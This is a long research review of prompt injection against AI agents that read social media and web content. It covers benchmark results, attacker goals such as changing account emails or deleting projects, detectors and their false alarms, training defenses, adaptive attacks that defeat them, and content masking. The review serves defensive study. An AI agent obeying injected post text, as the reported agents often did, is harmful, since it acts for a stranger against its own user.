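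The value of *k* is even less certain. On the open web it is close to zero for most people. If one page in 124,000 is affected, an agent that opened 100 random pages a day would take more than three years to encounter one injection. An agent that read Moltbook's 15 newest posts every half hour would encounter 100 suspected injections in about 40 days. The rates on Facebook, X and LinkedIn could be higher, lower or in between, because neither Khodayari and colleagues nor Google measured logged-in feeds.

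An agent may encounter injected instructions more or less often than the platform-wide average, because attackers can choose where to post. For example, an attacker can target a brand-monitoring agent by putting instructions in many posts that mention its client.

The formula also applies when many agents read one post, with *k* as the number of agents. With a hundred agents and a 0.6 percent chance of success on each, the attacker would again have a 45 percent chance of at least one success. But agents that run on the same model will tend to respond alike, so the attacker would be more likely to fail on every agent, and a post that worked on one would probably work on most of the others.

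## How often do agents obey injected posts in controlled tests?

The models that Khodayari and colleagues tested could only write summaries. To test whether a post can make an agent act, researchers build copies of websites, plant injected instructions in them and give an agent a signed-in account. In such tests, older models began to follow injected posts on a copy of Reddit between a third and three-fifths of the time, but they seldom completed the attacker's goal. Newer models resist those posts much better, but some still carry out the attacker's goal in about two in five cases when they need the page's advice to do the user's task.

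### WASP and its two measures

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) argued in *WASP* that earlier tests gave the attacker too much power. For example, someone who controls a shop's checkout page can collect card numbers without an agent's help. Their benchmark therefore limits the attacker to what an ordinary user can do. It runs private copies of a Reddit-like forum and GitLab, a site where programmers share code and report problems as "issues". The attacker can write posts, issues and comments, but can't change the page layout, add pop-ups or edit what other people wrote.

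The attacker has 21 goals, 9 on the forum and 12 on GitLab. The forum goals include changing the email address on the user's account, deleting one of the user's posts and leaking the list of people the user has blocked. The GitLab goals include deleting a project and adding the attacker as a project owner. The user asks the agent either to comment on a post or issue or to upvote it (a thumbs-up on GitLab). Each goal is paired with both user tasks and written in two formats, which makes 84 cases.

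Evtimov and colleagues measured diversion and completion separately. Diversion means the agent starts working toward the attacker's goal, which a second language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions. Completion means the agent achieves that goal, such as putting the attacker's email address on the account. A program checks this from the final state of the website.

Depending on the model and the setup, the injections diverted agents in 17 to 86 percent of cases, but agents completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 percent. OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates, with 72 diversions and 14 completions in 84 cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 45 diversions and 3 completions. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

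Evtimov and colleagues call the gap "security by incompetence". The same agents completed only 2 to 21 percent of a set of ordinary tasks on the two sites when nobody was attacking them, and o1 did best. The team found GPT-4o clicking on irrelevant things even when its reasoning showed that it was trying to do what the attacker asked. They warned that attacks might succeed more often as agents improved.

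Diversion is therefore the better test of whether a model can tell a stranger's instruction from its user's. Completion better reflects the damage done, but it also depends on how well the agent can use a website.

The main figures also come from tests where the attacker knows what the user asked for, which a stranger writing a comment usually won't. Without this knowledge, the diversion rate fell from 50 to 32 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 23 to 7 percent for GPT-4o. Both models' prompts included a warning about injections in this comparison.

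### Why did agents do worse on the forum?

In February 2026 a team led by Microsoft ran WASP again with four OpenAI models. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, counted an attack as successful if it diverted the agent, whether or not the agent finished. These are their results for agents without defenses:

| Model | Forum (36 cases) | GitLab (48 cases) |
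|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.2% | 20.8% |
| o1 | 36.1% | 29.2% |
| o3-mini | 61.1% | 14.6% |
| o4-mini | 52.8% | 25.0% |

Across the four models, agents were diverted in 71 of 144 forum cases (49 percent) and 43 of 192 GitLab cases (22 percent). Kolluri and colleagues don't explain the difference.

One likely reason is that the attacker's goals differ between the two sites. Several forum goals are just to post a comment or cast a vote, which is close to what the user asked for, so little about the injected request stands out as odd. Most GitLab goals involve access keys, ownership or deletion, which have nothing to do with leaving a comment.

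The agents also had more trouble with the forum than with GitLab, taking about 8.5 steps per case compared with fewer than 6, and completing fewer of the user's own tasks. The injections can't be the whole cause, because the forum was still harder when Kolluri and colleagues hid the injected text from the agent. An agent that takes extra steps has more chances to return to the post and obey it. The reviewer deciding what counts as diversion might also mistake some confusion for obedience.

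Neither explanation means that a forum post is more persuasive than a GitLab issue. To test that, researchers would have to use the same goals on both sites.

### Criticisms of WASP

WASP's injections follow a few fixed templates, and developers train newer models to resist such attacks. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that these injections are now too weak to test a defense properly. The ceLLMate researchers replaced them with 12 scripts that carry out the GitLab goals directly, as a completely hijacked agent would. This is a good way to measure how much damage a defense would let through, but it can't show how often an agent gets hijacked.

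A real attacker can also rewrite a post that fails to hijack an agent. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) argues for testing defenses against attackers who adapt like this. It grades hijacking on three levels, compared with two in WASP.

More seriously for anyone interested in social media, WASP's user tasks don't require the agent to read the post. An agent can upvote a post without knowing what is in it. Agents that summarize threads or sort complaints have to read the attacker's text, so WASP may understate their risk. It also makes defenses that hide the post look more effective than they are, including the one Kolluri and colleagues built, which blocked every attack.

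Finally, the completion rate counts failed attempts to follow an injected instruction as safe behavior. For example, an agent that tries to change the user's email address but can't find the settings page gets the same score as one that ignores the instruction.

### Injections in text the agent has to read

In October 2026, Seip, Markovinović and Hein published a revised set of 42 WASP cases and two sets of harder ones in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use*. They had noticed that in the original cases, the user's tasks took one or two steps while some of the attacker's goals took many, so an agent might appear to resist only because obeying was too much work. In the revised cases, the agent can reach some goals on the page it already has open, some on the next page and others only after several pages. The researchers also added a very easy goal, which the attacker achieves as soon as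 the agent opens a particular web address.

In two of the cases, one on each site, the injection is in a stranger's comment in an otherwise harmless discussion, rather than in the main post or issue. Seip and colleagues describe this as the weakest position an attacker can have. It is also the easiest position to get on a real social network.

The harder sets make the agent depend on a page that the attacker can write to. In the first, the user might ask the agent to install a program by following the advice in a thread, and the injection presents a harmful action as a necessary step. In the second, the attacker doesn't change the task but replaces a value that the agent needs, such as an email address or download location. The figures below are for agents without added defenses and include only completed attacks.

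| Test cases | Must the agent use text an attacker could have written? | Qwen3.8-27B | GPT-5.6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised WASP (42) | No | 4.8% | 7.1% |
| Harmful step among the instructions (65) | Yes | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| Swapped value (78) | Yes | 43.6% | 38.5% |

Qwen had three tries at each case, and a single success was enough to count. GPT-5.6-Luna had one.

The agents in the first row seem to have ignored most of the injections. Their low rates weren't due to incompetence, because they completed 82 and 98 percent of the user's tasks. GPT-5.6-Luna's rate was more than five times as high in the other two sets. Some of that increase may be due to changes in the attacks, since Seip and colleagues also used different goals and made the injections less conspicuous. The increase is still a strong reason not to rely on a good WASP score when choosing an agent to read complaints.

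All the successful attacks in the revised WASP cases were on GitLab, two with Qwen and three with GPT-5.6-Luna. Kolluri and colleagues found the opposite order between GitLab and the forum, although they counted diversions, used older models and kept the original goals. The comment buried in the forum thread failed every time, but a single case is weak evidence about buried comments in general.

In the set with a harmful step, attacks succeeded most often when placed in a shared document on a file-storage site, with rates of 76 percent for Qwen and 67 percent for GPT-5.6-Luna. On the forum and a workplace chat service, the rates were between 13 and 38 percent. The user's wording made less difference. GPT-5.6-Luna completed the attack in 43 percent of cases with vague requests and 36 percent with precise ones, and with so few cases this gap could be due to chance.

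The cases with swapped values fit the term "prompt injection" only loosely. In 40 of them, the user wants a plug-in for a text editor, and a forum comment recommends a malicious copy of it, though the genuine answer is in the same thread. An agent that installs the copy gives the user a malicious program, whether it mistook the comment for an order from its user or only believed bad advice, as a person might.

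Seip and colleagues also ran ten of their hardest cases on two newer Claude models with Anthropic's normal safeguards switched on. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten attacks and completed all ten user tasks. Claude Sonnet 5 obeyed two, both emails from someone posing as a colleague. With only ten cases, a model that obeyed 10 percent of such attacks would still have about a one in three chance of resisting them all.

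### How the software around the model changes the result

The same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another, and much depends on the program around the model, often called a harness. *Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested six open-source harness configurations, each with seven models.

They also dealt with the problem of incompetence. Each attack has a harmless twin that requires the same actions on the same page. If an agent resists the attack but also fails the twin, the researchers leave the case out, because the agent may simply have been unable to use the page. The attack success rate, which counts only completed unsafe actions, is then

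completed attacks ÷ (completed attacks + attacks resisted by an agent that could do the task)

Suppose an agent completes 20 of 100 attacks, resists 40 and can't operate the page in the other 40. This method excludes the last 40 and divides by 60, which gives a rate of 33 percent instead of the ordinary 20 percent.

For prompt injection, the choice of harness affected the rates more than the choice of model did. Averaged over the seven models, the rates ranged from 8.0 percent with the harness Skyvern 1.0 to 49.4 percent with SeeAct. Averaged over the harnesses, they ranged from 27.8 percent for Qwen3-VL-30B to 37.6 percent for GPT-5.1.

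Skyvern 2.0 had a rate of 39.8 percent, about five times that of version 1.0. It was also the best of the six harnesses at completing tasks, which may partly explain the higher rate.

Wu and colleagues traced some of the differences to how each harness handles the user's request. Skyvern 1.0 repeats the original goal to its model during planning. Agent-E, another harness, divides the work among several models. In some runs, one model copied an injected instruction into a plan and the next treated the plan as trustworthy, much as Bankrbot did with Grok's replies. When the researchers also gave Agent-E's planning model the user's original words, that model stopped 44 percent of the attacks that had got past the earlier stages, up from 19 percent.

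The 49.4 percent for SeeAct includes unsafe actions on pages with no injected text to obey. These pages only offered an opportunity to do something unsafe, such as a credit card field in a form for choosing courses. SeeAct took the unsafe action on 50.0 percent of them, about the same rate as on pages with an injection, so it seems to have filled in whatever it was shown. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, reports that deceptive page content without an injected instruction led five harnesses running GPT-4o to take unsafe actions in 67.5 percent of cases on average.

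In both studies the attacker could add things like form fields or pop-ups, which a commenter can't add. The harnesses might therefore rank differently in a test that used only posts.

### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic's published attack success rates for browser agents have fallen close to zero. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, citing Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 2.0 percent of cases after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8.

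This is a large improvement, but zero out of 129 doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If the scenarios were independent, a model that obeyed 1 percent of the time would still pass all 129 about a quarter of the time. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model. The company's *System Card* (2026), dated September 1, presents Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two versions of its most capable model.

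Older Claude figures show how much depends on the method of counting.

| Model and test | Attempts or cases | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser | 100 attempts per environment | 8.0% of attacks | 1.4% of attacks |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 attempt | 17.8% | – |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Anthropic calculated the Opus 4.5 figures by dividing the number of successful attacks by the number the model encountered. The Opus 4.6 figures, which VentureBeat took from a February 2026 system card, show how often an attacker had succeeded within a given number of attempts.

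A model could therefore score 1.4 percent by the first method and far worse by the second. If each attack had an independent 1.4 percent chance of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 76 percent chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts are not independent. At 17.8 percent per attempt, independent attacks on Opus 4.6 would almost certainly have succeeded well before the 200th attempt, yet in about a fifth of scenarios none did. Attacks probably never work in some scenarios and work quickly in others.

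None of these figures cover OpenAI's or Google's models, but outside researchers have tested both. The GPT-5.6-Luna results from Seip and colleagues are one example. In *Harness Matters*, Wu and colleagues measured rates of 14.3 percent for Google's Gemini Computer Use, running Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 16.7 percent for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, running Claude Haiku 4.5. In an earlier benchmark, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, injections worked on GPT-5 in 13 percent of tasks, the lowest rate among six models, and on DeepSeek-R1 in 43 percent, the highest. All of these developers have since released newer models.

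These results don't show that Anthropic's agents are safer than Google's, because they come from different tests. The zero for Opus 5 comes from Anthropic's own test, while the 14.3 percent for Gemini comes from an outside test that used different attacks and excluded cases the agent couldn't handle. In the outside test, Anthropic's product did slightly worse than Google's, but it used an older model than Opus 5. The tests also differ in the harness, the safeguards and the number of attempts.

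The relevant attack success rate depends on the agent's job. An agent asked to summarize one thread may read only one hostile comment, so the rate for a single attempt is more relevant. An attacker can target a brand-monitoring agent with many posts, so the rate after 100 or 200 attempts is a better guide.

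## Can a model or a filter learn to ignore instructions in posts?

Models and filters can learn to reject most injected instructions that resemble their training examples, but an attacker who keeps revising a post can often get past them. Developers mark page text as data, train the model to ignore commands in it, or have another program scan it before the agent acts. These defenses lower the attack success rate but don't guarantee that an attack will fail.

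### Marking page text as data

The easiest defense to add changes only the prompt. The program around the model puts fixed strings of symbols, called delimiters, before and after each piece of page text and tells the model to treat everything between them as information. A method called spotlighting can also add marks within the text. Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the page text, so a stranger's comment isn't the last thing the model reads.

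*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defenses alone and in combination on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. Without a defense, the agent completed the attacker's goal in 13.3 percent of attacked runs. Pairs of defenses that only marked, rewrote or filtered text lowered this to 7.1 percent on average. When one defense in the pair restricted the agent's tools or checked its actions, the average was 1.7 percent.

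Marking text is therefore worth doing, but a model can disregard delimiters just as it can disregard role tags.

### Training on pairs of answers

In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in outside text. In one of their examples, the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a document. The document contains the word "omelette" and an unrelated question about the origins of yoga, which the researchers added as a stand-in for an injected instruction.

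The original model writes two answers. It first receives the user's request with the clean document and writes a recipe, which becomes the preferred answer. It then receives the yoga question alone, and its reply becomes the rejected answer. During training, the new model receives the request and the document with the yoga question in it, and learns to make the recipe more likely and the yoga answer less likely.

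For each pair, training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)])

Here *r* is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the new model gives an answer and the probability that the original gave it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the difference in *r* between the two answers. The loss falls when the new model favors the recipe over the yoga answer more strongly than the original did.

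The position of the simulated injections in the training examples greatly affects how well the model works. An earlier method, SecAlign, always put the injection at the end of the document. Models trained this way learned to ignore the last instruction, even when it was the user's own, and sometimes produced no output. The new model completed 15.5 percent of ordinary AgentDojo tasks when trained with injections only at the end, and 84.5 percent when about half of the injections were moved to the beginning.

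On WASP, the benchmark with the copied forum and GitLab, training a model with 70 billion parameters reduced diversions from 20.2 percent of cases to 1.2 percent. Completed attacks fell from 2.4 percent to zero, but this is a weaker result because the agent completed only two of the 84 attacks before training. The agent completed 59.5 percent of ordinary tasks after training, compared with 62.2 percent before.

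A complaint-sorting agent needs to understand commands in a post without carrying them out. The training seems to help with this too. When asked to paraphrase a command, the trained model did so correctly 78.9 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for the original model.

A model that resists injected instructions while using tools may still follow them while writing. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were diverted in at most 1.2 percent of WASP cases, but on SEP, a test of instruction following, they followed the injected instruction in 52.6 and 74.6 percent of cases, respectively. The trained model followed it in 4.0 percent. Newer versions have replaced both commercial models, but a good score on agent tasks is still weak evidence that a model will ignore injected instructions when it writes a summary.

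The trained model was also still vulnerable to an attack that used its internal workings to optimize the injected text. The attack succeeded 47.1 percent of the time, down from 98.1 percent without the training. *Meta-SecAlign* concludes that prompt injection "is not solved".

### Detectors that scan the page

A detector is a separate program, usually another language model, that looks for injections in a page or post. If it finds one, the software can withhold the text from the agent. A useful detector catches a large share of injections (its detection rate) and flags only a small share of harmless items (its false alarm rate).

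Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, tested five text detectors on the 84 malicious posts from WASP. PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to check whether a text contains malicious instructions, caught 61 percent, and the other four caught none. Liu and colleagues then trained one of those four on half of the WASP posts. It caught 90 percent of the other half but still none of the injections from other attacks, so it had apparently learned what WASP's posts look like.

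Perplexity's Comet browser includes a detector called BrowseSafe. The Decoder reports that its detection rate drops to 76 percent on multilingual attacks, and that text in visible parts of a page was harder to catch than text in the page's hidden code. Social media comments are usually visible. According to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, the security company Lasso got past the detector in 36 percent of its attempts within hours.

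In *WARD* (May 2026), Cao, Chen and colleagues introduced a detector that reads both a page's code and a screenshot. They trained it on about 177,000 examples, including posts and comments on imitation social networks. They then had an automated attacker look for text that the detector missed, retrained the detector on those failures, and repeated the process.

In October, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, released a collection of 38,675 pages with injections, most of them found on live websites. About a quarter of the injections are in user-generated content. Each page is paired with a matching page without the injection, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognizing the topic or layout. The team used some of the pairs to train a small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and kept the rest for testing.

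| Detector | Injections caught | Harmless items flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 61% of WASP posts | 0.25% of comments and issues | Liu and colleagues |
| Four other text detectors | 0% of WASP posts | 0–2.0% of comments and issues | Liu and colleagues |
| BrowseSafe | 67% of WASP cases | – | Cao and colleagues |
| WARD | 100% of WASP cases | 0.3–0.4% of steps on a Reddit-like site | Cao and colleagues |
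| BrowseSafe-Guard | 92–98% of test pages | 1.4–7.4% of test pages | *BrowseSafe++* |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96–97% of test pages | 13.8–15.1% of test pages | *BrowseSafe++* |

WARD looks best, but its developers ran the test, and WASP's injections follow a few fixed templates. Results for the same detector can also vary widely between studies. Cao and colleagues found that PromptArmor caught 99 percent of the WASP injections but flagged nearly half of the harmless pages in their own test set.

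BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the most advanced models. Using a separate detector also makes sense because a model may recognize an injection and follow it anyway. Across 15 models in *BrowseSafe++*, 74 percent of the injections that a model at least started to follow were ones the same model had flagged in a separate test.

### A thousand false alarms for ten hostile posts

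Suppose a brand monitor reads 100,000 posts, of which 10 contain injected instructions. Its detector catches 95 percent of injections and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless posts.

- Hostile posts flagged: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
- Harmless posts flagged: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

The detector flags about 1,000 harmless posts along with 9 or 10 hostile ones, so fewer than one flagged post in 100 is a real attack. Checking them all at 30 seconds each would take an employee more than eight hours. There is also a 40 percent chance that at least one hostile post gets through, if the detector's misses are independent.

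Benchmarks can make the same detector look far better because they often contain roughly equal numbers of hostile and harmless pages. With equal numbers, about 99 percent of its alarms would be correct. In general, if *h* is the share of posts that are hostile, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*hd* ÷ (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

When hostile posts are rare, *f* affects the share of correct alarms much more than *d* does. In the example, a perfect detection rate would still leave only 1 percent of alarms correct, while cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to nearly 9 percent. The share also depends on how common hostile posts are on the site. On Moltbook, 0.35 percent of posts matched an injection pattern. If that percentage of posts were hostile, a quarter of the original detector's alarms would be correct.

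The same problem appears in real data. *BrowseSafe++* built its collection starting from about 1.09 million pages that a deployed browser agent had read and a detector or a list of text patterns had flagged as suspicious. A panel of three language models judged that only 5.3 percent of them contained a real injection.

A company could avoid the manual work by discarding every flagged post. Losing 1 percent of posts at random would hardly affect a sentiment report, but the false alarms are unlikely to be random. If the detector tends to flag angry posts that demand action, the report will make the public seem calmer than it is, even if no one attacks the system.

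### Why posts are difficult to filter

Many harmless posts contain commands. Customers tell a company to cancel an order, refund their money or pass a message to the manager, and a complaint-sorting agent is partly meant to act on such requests. An attacker may inject a request for the same refund in the same words. The difference is whether the writer is entitled to the refund, which a detector can't determine from the post alone.

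People also quote commands to mock or report them. A post warning others about a prompt injection may reproduce the whole attack. Such texts caused many of the false matches in Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search. Cao and colleagues note that existing detectors often flag tutorials and support pages for similar reasons.

Sarcasm and slang also make detection harder. A joke telling a company to delete itself is phrased as an order, and a detector can misclassify a real instruction as a casual remark if it can't interpret the slang. The studies above don't measure either effect separately, but they do show that detectors rely heavily on obvious commands. When Liu and colleagues rewrote the WASP posts without explicit instructions, PromptArmor's detection rate fell to 36 percent.

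Filters that remove suspicious words instead of blocking the whole post can damage harmless text. In one *DefenseComposer* test, an agent had to copy the title "Help me", a common phrase in customer complaints, from one file to another. One defense added marks to the title, and a second then deleted "Help" because it looked like an instruction.

A detector that also receives the user's task, as WARD does, can check whether a request in a post fits that task. A refund request is out of place if the agent's job is to count complaints, but not if its job is to resolve them. Knowing the task therefore becomes less useful as the agent is given broader power to act.

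### What happens when attackers adapt

Most published tests run a defense against a fixed list of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested defenses against attackers who could try some text, see how the system reacted, revise the text and try again. The researchers automated this process and also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

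"The Attacker Moves Second" tested 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defense succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. With AgentDojo's fixed list of attacks, spotlighting and sandwiching had kept the success rate as low as 1 percent, but adaptive attacks raised it above 95 percent for both. Meta-SecAlign's rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Of four detectors, the most resistant let 71 percent of attacks succeed, and the other three let through more than 90 percent.

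Nasr and colleagues say that detectors could not catch many of the successful attack texts without flagging many more harmless texts. A brand monitor would then get thousands more false alarms. An earlier study by Zhan and colleagues, summarized in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), also defeated all eight indirect-injection defenses it tested, with success rates above 50 percent.

These results show that the defenses can fail, but not how often they fail against ordinary criminals. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the detector tests the automated attacker could see the detector's confidence score. Someone posting on a social network usually can't see how a private brand monitor responded. A public reply bot reveals more, and an attacker can buy a commercial browsing agent and test attacks on it in private.

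### Do layers of defense raise the attacker's cost?

Even Nasr and colleagues call detectors "useful" because they are easy to install and they stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the attacks Google found on the open web were unsophisticated. OWASP, which publishes software security guidance, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommend layering defenses. *Beyond Pattern Matching* argues that several detection methods are harder to evade at once if each relies on a different kind of evidence.

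Combining detectors helps only if they use different methods. When Liu and colleagues combined their five text detectors, the combination caught no more WASP posts than PromptArmor did alone, and false alarms on ordinary comments and issues rose from 0.25 to 2.5 percent. They estimate that at that rate the combination would wrongly flag about one harmless page in six, because a page contains several comments.

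*BrowseSafe++* provides the clearest 2026 evidence on how much effort an attacker needs. It tested an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, allowing an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. An attack counted only if it achieved its full goal.

| | Without detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
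| Within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Average attempts needed, counting failures as 64 | 9.7 | 17.0 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector made the attacker work harder, but a program can make seven more attempts very easily. The extra attempts would be harder on a real social network if each one needed a new post, and moderators would have more chances to notice. With the detector on, the user also lost about one ordinary task in 15.

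The choice of model mattered more than the detector. With no detector, the same kind of attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 30.7 percent of tasks within 64 attempts. The rate was 7.9 percent when the goal was to change something, such as a file or a message, and 40.6 percent when the goal was only to alter the agent's answer, so false summaries remained the greater risk.

Adding more defenses doesn't always increase protection. In *DefenseComposer*, combining delimiters with a tool restriction cut completed attacks from 13.3 to 0.4 percent, while the agent still finished 77.5 percent of harmless tasks. A combination of four defenses stopped every attack on the paper's fixed list, but the agent finished only 5 percent of harmless tasks. Most of those failures occurred because one defense changed text that another defense or a tool needed. When the researchers tailored attacks to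 each combination, 8 percent succeeded against each.

*DefenseComposer* and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) both support layering defenses if the layers do different jobs. In the second paper, which tested direct injections, the strongest defenses that relied on the model's own judgment failed after 247 to 277 rounds of attack, while a filter on the model's output prevented all leaks in 15,000 attacks. An output filter would help less against a false summary, which may contain nothing secret.

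The protection an agent needs depends on what it can do. A company may accept an occasional distorted entry in a report that an employee checks. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) argues that even a very small failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email or a bank account. Such an agent needs limits that still hold when the detector misses a hostile post and the model follows its instructions.

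## Can an agent do its job without seeing the post's text?

An agent can do many jobs without reading a post if a second model reads it and reports back in a format too restricted to contain an instruction. This defense, called content isolation, works even when no model recognizes the attack. It protects the agent's actions much better than its answers, because a hostile post can still make the second model report something false.

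### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted content. An ordinary program, the controller, passes requests between them and stores text under variable names.

If a user asks for a summary of a thread, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the thread, store it as VAR1 and have the quarantined model summarize it. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and reports to the privileged model only that it is ready. The privileged model then instructs the controller to show VAR2 to the user. It never receives the text of the thread or the summary. In this design, the Reddit comment that hijacked Comet would have reached only the quarantined model, which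 couldn't have opened Gmail.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets the text reach the privileged model removes the protection. Hiding the text also doesn't make the values in it correct. If the privileged model sends a document to an address that the quarantined model found in an email, an attacker may have chosen that address. In 2025, Willison welcomed CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that addresses a flaw in the design by checking where each piece of data may go.

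A privileged model that receives only variable names also can't base a decision on a post's content, so it can't route a complaint to the right department. As an exception, Willison allowed the quarantined model to return a category from a fixed list, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends this exception to numbers and true-or-false answers. In the paper's shopping agent, the quarantined model scores each customer review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the number of reviews and the median of each score. An attacker can control the scores of a hostile review, but if there are 21 reviews, changing one can move a median only as far as the next score in the ranking.

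### How Untrusted Content Masking works

A browsing agent has to see a page to use it, and the page mixes the site's own buttons with users' text. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) separate the two using the code that describes the page's structure. A site usually displays all its comments through the same component, so the code shows where users' text will appear, regardless of its content.

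1. The site's owner labels every region that can hold untrusted content, including usernames and images.
2. Before the agent sees the page, a script replaces each of these regions with a placeholder that has a name and number, such as "comment:3". The agent still sees the menus, buttons and layout.
3. If the agent needs information from a comment, it names the placeholder, writes a question and chooses the type of answer. The answer can be a yes or no, a number within a stated range, a date, or an item from a fixed list.
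4. The quarantined model reads that one comment and writes its reasoning and an answer. The program discards the reasoning and passes on the answer only if it has the right type.

In Jacob and colleagues' design, a developer decides in advance what the quarantined model will report, but here the agent can ask whatever its task requires. It can question each placeholder at most five times per task, and a list can have at most ten items. These caps and a rule in the agent's prompt keep it from reconstructing a comment letter by letter.

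### Four categories and two bits

In the earlier furniture retailer example, the hostile complaint describes a broken table and demands an urgent label, a refund and another customer's address. With masking, the retailer's agent receives only a placeholder for the complaint's text. It has the quarantined model assign the complaint to one of four categories: urgent, damaged goods, late delivery or other.

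An answer chosen from *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits of information, so a choice among four categories carries at most two bits and a yes or no at most one. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) ranks types of answer by this capacity and treats the capacity of free text as unlimited.

With two bits, the attacker can select one of four labels that the retailer wrote. The post's demands for a refund and an address aren't passed on, because neither is one of the labels. But "urgent" is, so the attacker can still move the post to the front of the queue. The retailer still has to check what each label triggers, such as an automatic refund.

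Many small answers can together carry enough information to encode a command. Five questions with ten options each allow 100,000 combinations, or about 16.6 bits, and a number with a wide range can carry more. Two hundred comments sorted into four categories carry up to 400 bits, enough for a 50-character command. However, the agent would have to decode the labels into letters, and its task doesn't include that step. Jacob and colleagues limit how long a list of answers can be to rule out this kind of decoding.

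### What masking costs and what it stops

Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites, including a forum, a customer support site, a bank and an online shop. Each had ten tasks, half of which required information from masked regions. They tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, but the median cost per task was 1.05 to 1.84 times as high. About 15 percent of tasks cost less with masking, perhaps because the agent had less clutter to look through.

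These sites were easier for the agents because the researchers had labeled every element correctly and many of the questions had short answers, such as the number of votes on a forum post. For a harder test, Nikolić and colleagues labeled GitLab by hand and tried 41 kinds of task. The agents still completed most of them but gave up on four that required free text, such as a contributor's name or email address.

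In a separate test, reported in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran a masked agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 154 GitLab tasks. It completed 75.3 percent of them, compared with 64.9 percent for an ordinary browser agent using the same model. But it cost an average of $4.01 per task, while ordinary browser agents averaged $0.16 across the study.

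That gap is far larger than 1.84 to 1, mainly because the studies made different comparisons. Nikolić and colleagues compared one agent with and without masking and reported medians, which a few very expensive failures hardly affect. Chow and colleagues reported averages, and allowed the masked agent up to 120 steps but the ordinary one only 30. The lower ratio is a better estimate of what masking itself adds. A company that runs a cheap agent could still face a much larger increase if it switched to this one.

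Nikolić and colleagues strengthened WASP's 12 GitLab attacks by making the injected instructions less conspicuous and changing the user's task so that the agent had to learn what the hostile issue said before choosing a reply. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 17 percent of the attacks without a defense, 8 percent with a warning in its prompt and none with masking. Twelve attacks are too few to prove much by themselves, but zero is the expected result with masking because the agent never received the text. Chow and colleagues also recorded no successful attacks on the masked agent in 48 GitLab cases, but their undefended agents on the same model resisted all 48 too.

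### Control of actions and control of answers

Masking is meant to stop a post from giving the agent a new task, such as deleting a project when it was asked for a comment. The answers the agent gets may still be false. Nikolić and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that an attacker whose text reaches the quarantined model can make it return any answer of the permitted type.

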